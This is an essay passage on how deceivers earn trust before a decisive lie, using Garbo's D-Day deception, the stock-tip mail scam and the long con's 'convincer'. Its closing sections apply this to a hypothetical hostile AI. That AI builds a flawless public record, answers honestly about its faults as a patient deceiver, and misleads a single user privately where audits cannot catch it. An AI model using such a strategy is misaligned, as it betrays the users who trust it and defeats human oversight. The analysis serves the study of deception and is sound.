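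Garbo's team did the same with the Normandy landings. On 5 June 1944 he told the Germans to expect an urgent message at three the next morning. It would report that troops in a camp at Southampton had received embarkation kit, including vomit bags, and seemed about to leave for France. The German radio operator failed to come on air, so the warning got through only after the landings had begun, and Garbo told the Germans he was disgusted. The delay helped him, because his record now included a true warning of the invasion and the Germans could blame only themselves for missing it.

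On 9 June he sent his most important lie, reporting that an American army group under General Patton had not yet left south-east England. He said the landings in Normandy were "a large scale diversionary operation", as quoted by The Local, and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais, much further north. The army group's 11 divisions did not exist, but the Germans kept 21 divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August, waiting for them to attack.

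No second landing came, yet on 29 July the Germans told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross. An enemy may change its plans, so a false report about them can pass for an honest mistake, as in Benabou and Laroque's model.

Like the enemy in Sobel's model, Garbo was truthful until the stakes were high. The Germans could confirm some of his reports, but only after events had made those reports worthless. The official history of British wartime intelligence, which MI5 cites, concludes that the Germans, in Spain at least, were so flooded with his information that they stopped trying to infiltrate Britain. This left them with fewer ways to check what he told them. *Fortitude South*, an American army intelligence article on the Federation of American Scientists website, reports the view that the British had caught or turned every German spy, in which case other agents' agreement with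 Garbo was not independent confirmation.

### How much the lie achieved

Historians disagree about Garbo's effect on the battle. MI5 says that Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander-in-chief, overruled Rommel's proposal to move divisions from the Pas de Calais to Normandy. It quotes the official history's view that the divisions' arrival "really might have tipped the balance". According to FAS, Rundstedt cited Garbo's reports in accounts of his meetings with Field Marshal Keitel.

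The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in *D-Day Deception* that the Allies could have succeeded without the deception plan, and that writers persistently exaggerate its effect. HistoryNet summarises two of her reasons. Allied bombing had so damaged the French transport network that the German divisions probably couldn't have reached Normandy in time anyway. The Germans had also expected an invasion in the Pas de Calais from the start, so Garbo at best reinforced what they already believed.

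The bombing argument concerns what the divisions could have done, and the Germans may still have believed the whole message. The other argument matters more here, because commanders who already expected an attack in the Pas de Calais might have accepted the same story from an agent with no record. But by 9 June the Allies had been ashore in Normandy for three days, which should have shaken that expectation, and a trusted source who explained the landings away may have kept the Germans from abandoning it. To settle this, a historian would need to know how they would have treated the same message from an unproven agent.

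### A perfect record made by post

A swindler can also produce a record of correct answers without knowing anything. He writes to 6,400 people about a share index, telling half of them that it will rise next week and half that it will fall. Whichever happens, 3,200 people have received a correct tip. Each week he repeats this with only the people whose last tip was correct. After six weeks and 12,600 letters, 100 people have seen only correct tips, and he asks each of them for $500 for the next one. If they all pay, he collects $50,000.

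The mathematician John Allen Paulos made the scheme famous in his book *Innumeracy*, but it is older than that. In *Letters from a clairvoyant*, the science journalist Hans van Maanen traced it to a 1957 television drama and the 1954 magazine story on which the drama was based. He cites no real case, so the scheme is best treated as an illustration of how a record can mislead.

Each of the hundred people who received six correct tips can check them in old newspapers. In *Predictions about the Prediction Scam*, Pun, Parsons and colleagues (2008) point out that the swindler needs no other source of credibility, because victims can verify the proof themselves. They also describe a faster version that needs only one round of emails. Six predictions per message give 64 possible combinations, so 6,400 emails would give 100 people a perfect set.

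A reader who doesn't know about the other letters can reason sensibly and still be misled. Someone who guesses gets six such tips right once in 64 tries, so a reader who first gave the sender a 1% chance of being able to predict the market would now put it at about 39%. But the swindler was certain to end up with a hundred impressed readers however little he knew, so his record is not evidence of skill to anyone who knows how he made it. His seventh tip is as likely to be wrong as right.

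Suspecting the scheme helps a recipient less than one might expect. Any given recipient has a one in 64 chance of seeing six correct tips under the scheme, the same as by luck, so the run is equally strong evidence for real skill over either explanation. The recipient's best protection is a realistic estimate, made before the tips arrive, of how likely the letter-writer is to have that skill. If one letter-writer in a million could really predict the market every week, six correct tips would raise the chance only to about one in 16,000.

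Asking another recipient is a much better test. Only 99 of the other 6,399 received the same six correct tips, so more than 98% of them received at least one wrong tip.

### The staged win

In the long con, which American swindlers perfected in the early twentieth century, the money a victim received was his evidence that the scheme worked. *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940) draws on conversations with the swindlers to describe it. Maurer, a linguist studying criminal slang, admits changing some names and details to protect people.

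The swindle has ten steps. One swindler wins the victim's confidence, then a partner shows the victim how to make a large sum dishonestly, for instance by betting on a race whose result the gang claims to know. In the fifth step, which swindlers called "the convincer", they let him make a substantial profit. Then they work out how much he can raise, send him home to fetch it, and take it from him in a "big store", a fake gambling club or broker's office where the other customers are gang members. One version was called the payoff because of the early winnings, according to CrimeReads' *The Evolution and Art of the Big Con*.

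The convincer, a profit that a con gang lets its victim make, is a manufactured record. The victim has seen the method work, but the gang decided the result, so his profit proves only that they chose to pay him. He is like a reader who checks an oracle's answers on websites that the oracle wrote.

Investment scams still use this step. FinCEN (2023), the financial crimes office of the US Treasury, warned banks about fake trading sites that show victims invented returns. The scammer may let a victim withdraw a small amount before urging them to invest more. One warning sign for banks is a customer who receives a deposit equal to or slightly above what they had sent, then sends much larger payments. Because the returns are invented, a scammer can show a victim months of success and pay for only a single withdrawal.

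Con men and police officials both told Maurer that roughly 90% of victims never complained to the police. Victims thought they were cheating somebody else, so they couldn't report the crime without admitting their own part in it. The same secret would have made it awkward to ask a banker or a friend about the plan beforehand.

That silence is one reason these cases can't show how often a good record makes a lie succeed. Maurer's figure is a guess about crimes that nobody reported. In September 2026 FinCEN counted 33,904 reports from financial institutions of suspected digital-asset investment scams, involving about $12.7 billion over a little more than two years. That total doesn't show how many people were approached, received an early payment, or quit with the money. Garbo is famous because he succeeded and Britain later opened its files. An agent whose true reports failed to convince the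 enemy would have left much less to write about.

### Con artist and answerer compared

An AI that answers questions differs from all three deceivers in how it gets its record.

| | Garbo | Stock-tip swindler | Long-con gang | AI answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a true report | Helps the enemy, unless late or trivial | Half the remaining readers each week | The winnings | Usually nothing |
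| Number of correct answers possible | Few of any importance | Six, starting from 6,400 readers | One or a few wins | Practically unlimited |
| Can others confirm the record? | Only through later events | Other recipients would refute it | The apparent witnesses are in the gang | Yes, for questions that others can ask |
| Selected or complete? | Selected | Selected | Staged | Complete, if the reader keeps and checks every answer |

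MI5 had to approve everything Garbo sent, because a true and timely report could have killed Allied soldiers. An AI with a hostile aim would lose nothing by telling the truth about chemistry or grammar, but it might lose something by answering honestly about its own faults or about how to detect deception by systems like it. Correct answers to those questions would be somewhat better evidence of good faith than correct answers about chemistry, since some deceivers would be unwilling to give them. A patient deceiver might still do so.

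The swindler can't extend his record for long, because ten correct tips in a row would leave him with about six readers. An AI can give every user thousands of correct answers, though in the worked example the first ten accounted for most of the effect.

A swindler's victim who asked around would usually uncover the fraud. Someone who asked around about an accurate AI would find that other users and public audits support its record, which would make its next answer more believable. But those sources don't check an answer that only one person receives, so an AI could mislead one user about a private decision without adding an error to the public record.

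Some users can see an unusually good record by chance, even when nobody selects them. Suppose a chatbot is right 97% of the time and a million people each ask it a hundred unrelated questions. The average user sees three errors, but about 48,000 users see none, which gives them reason to trust the chatbot more than it deserves. If they could see the other users' records, they would learn that it is right 97% of the time, whereas the stock-tip swindler's victims would learn from his other letters that he cannot predict stocks.

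Human deceivers don't always have to fake their authority. Garbo's warnings about North Africa and Normandy were true, and the Germans rewarded him for that accuracy as well as for his inventions. But each of these human records rested on something false that the victim could in principle have discovered before the decisive lie. A reliable spy in Glasgow might have found that Garbo's agents didn't exist. Human schemes also depend on the people who know about them. Garbo's wife had helped set up the network, and the National Archives' files show that she soon seemed to be the biggest threat to it.

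An AI that has answered correctly needs no imaginary agents and no accomplices, so someone who investigated its past answers would find nothing false.
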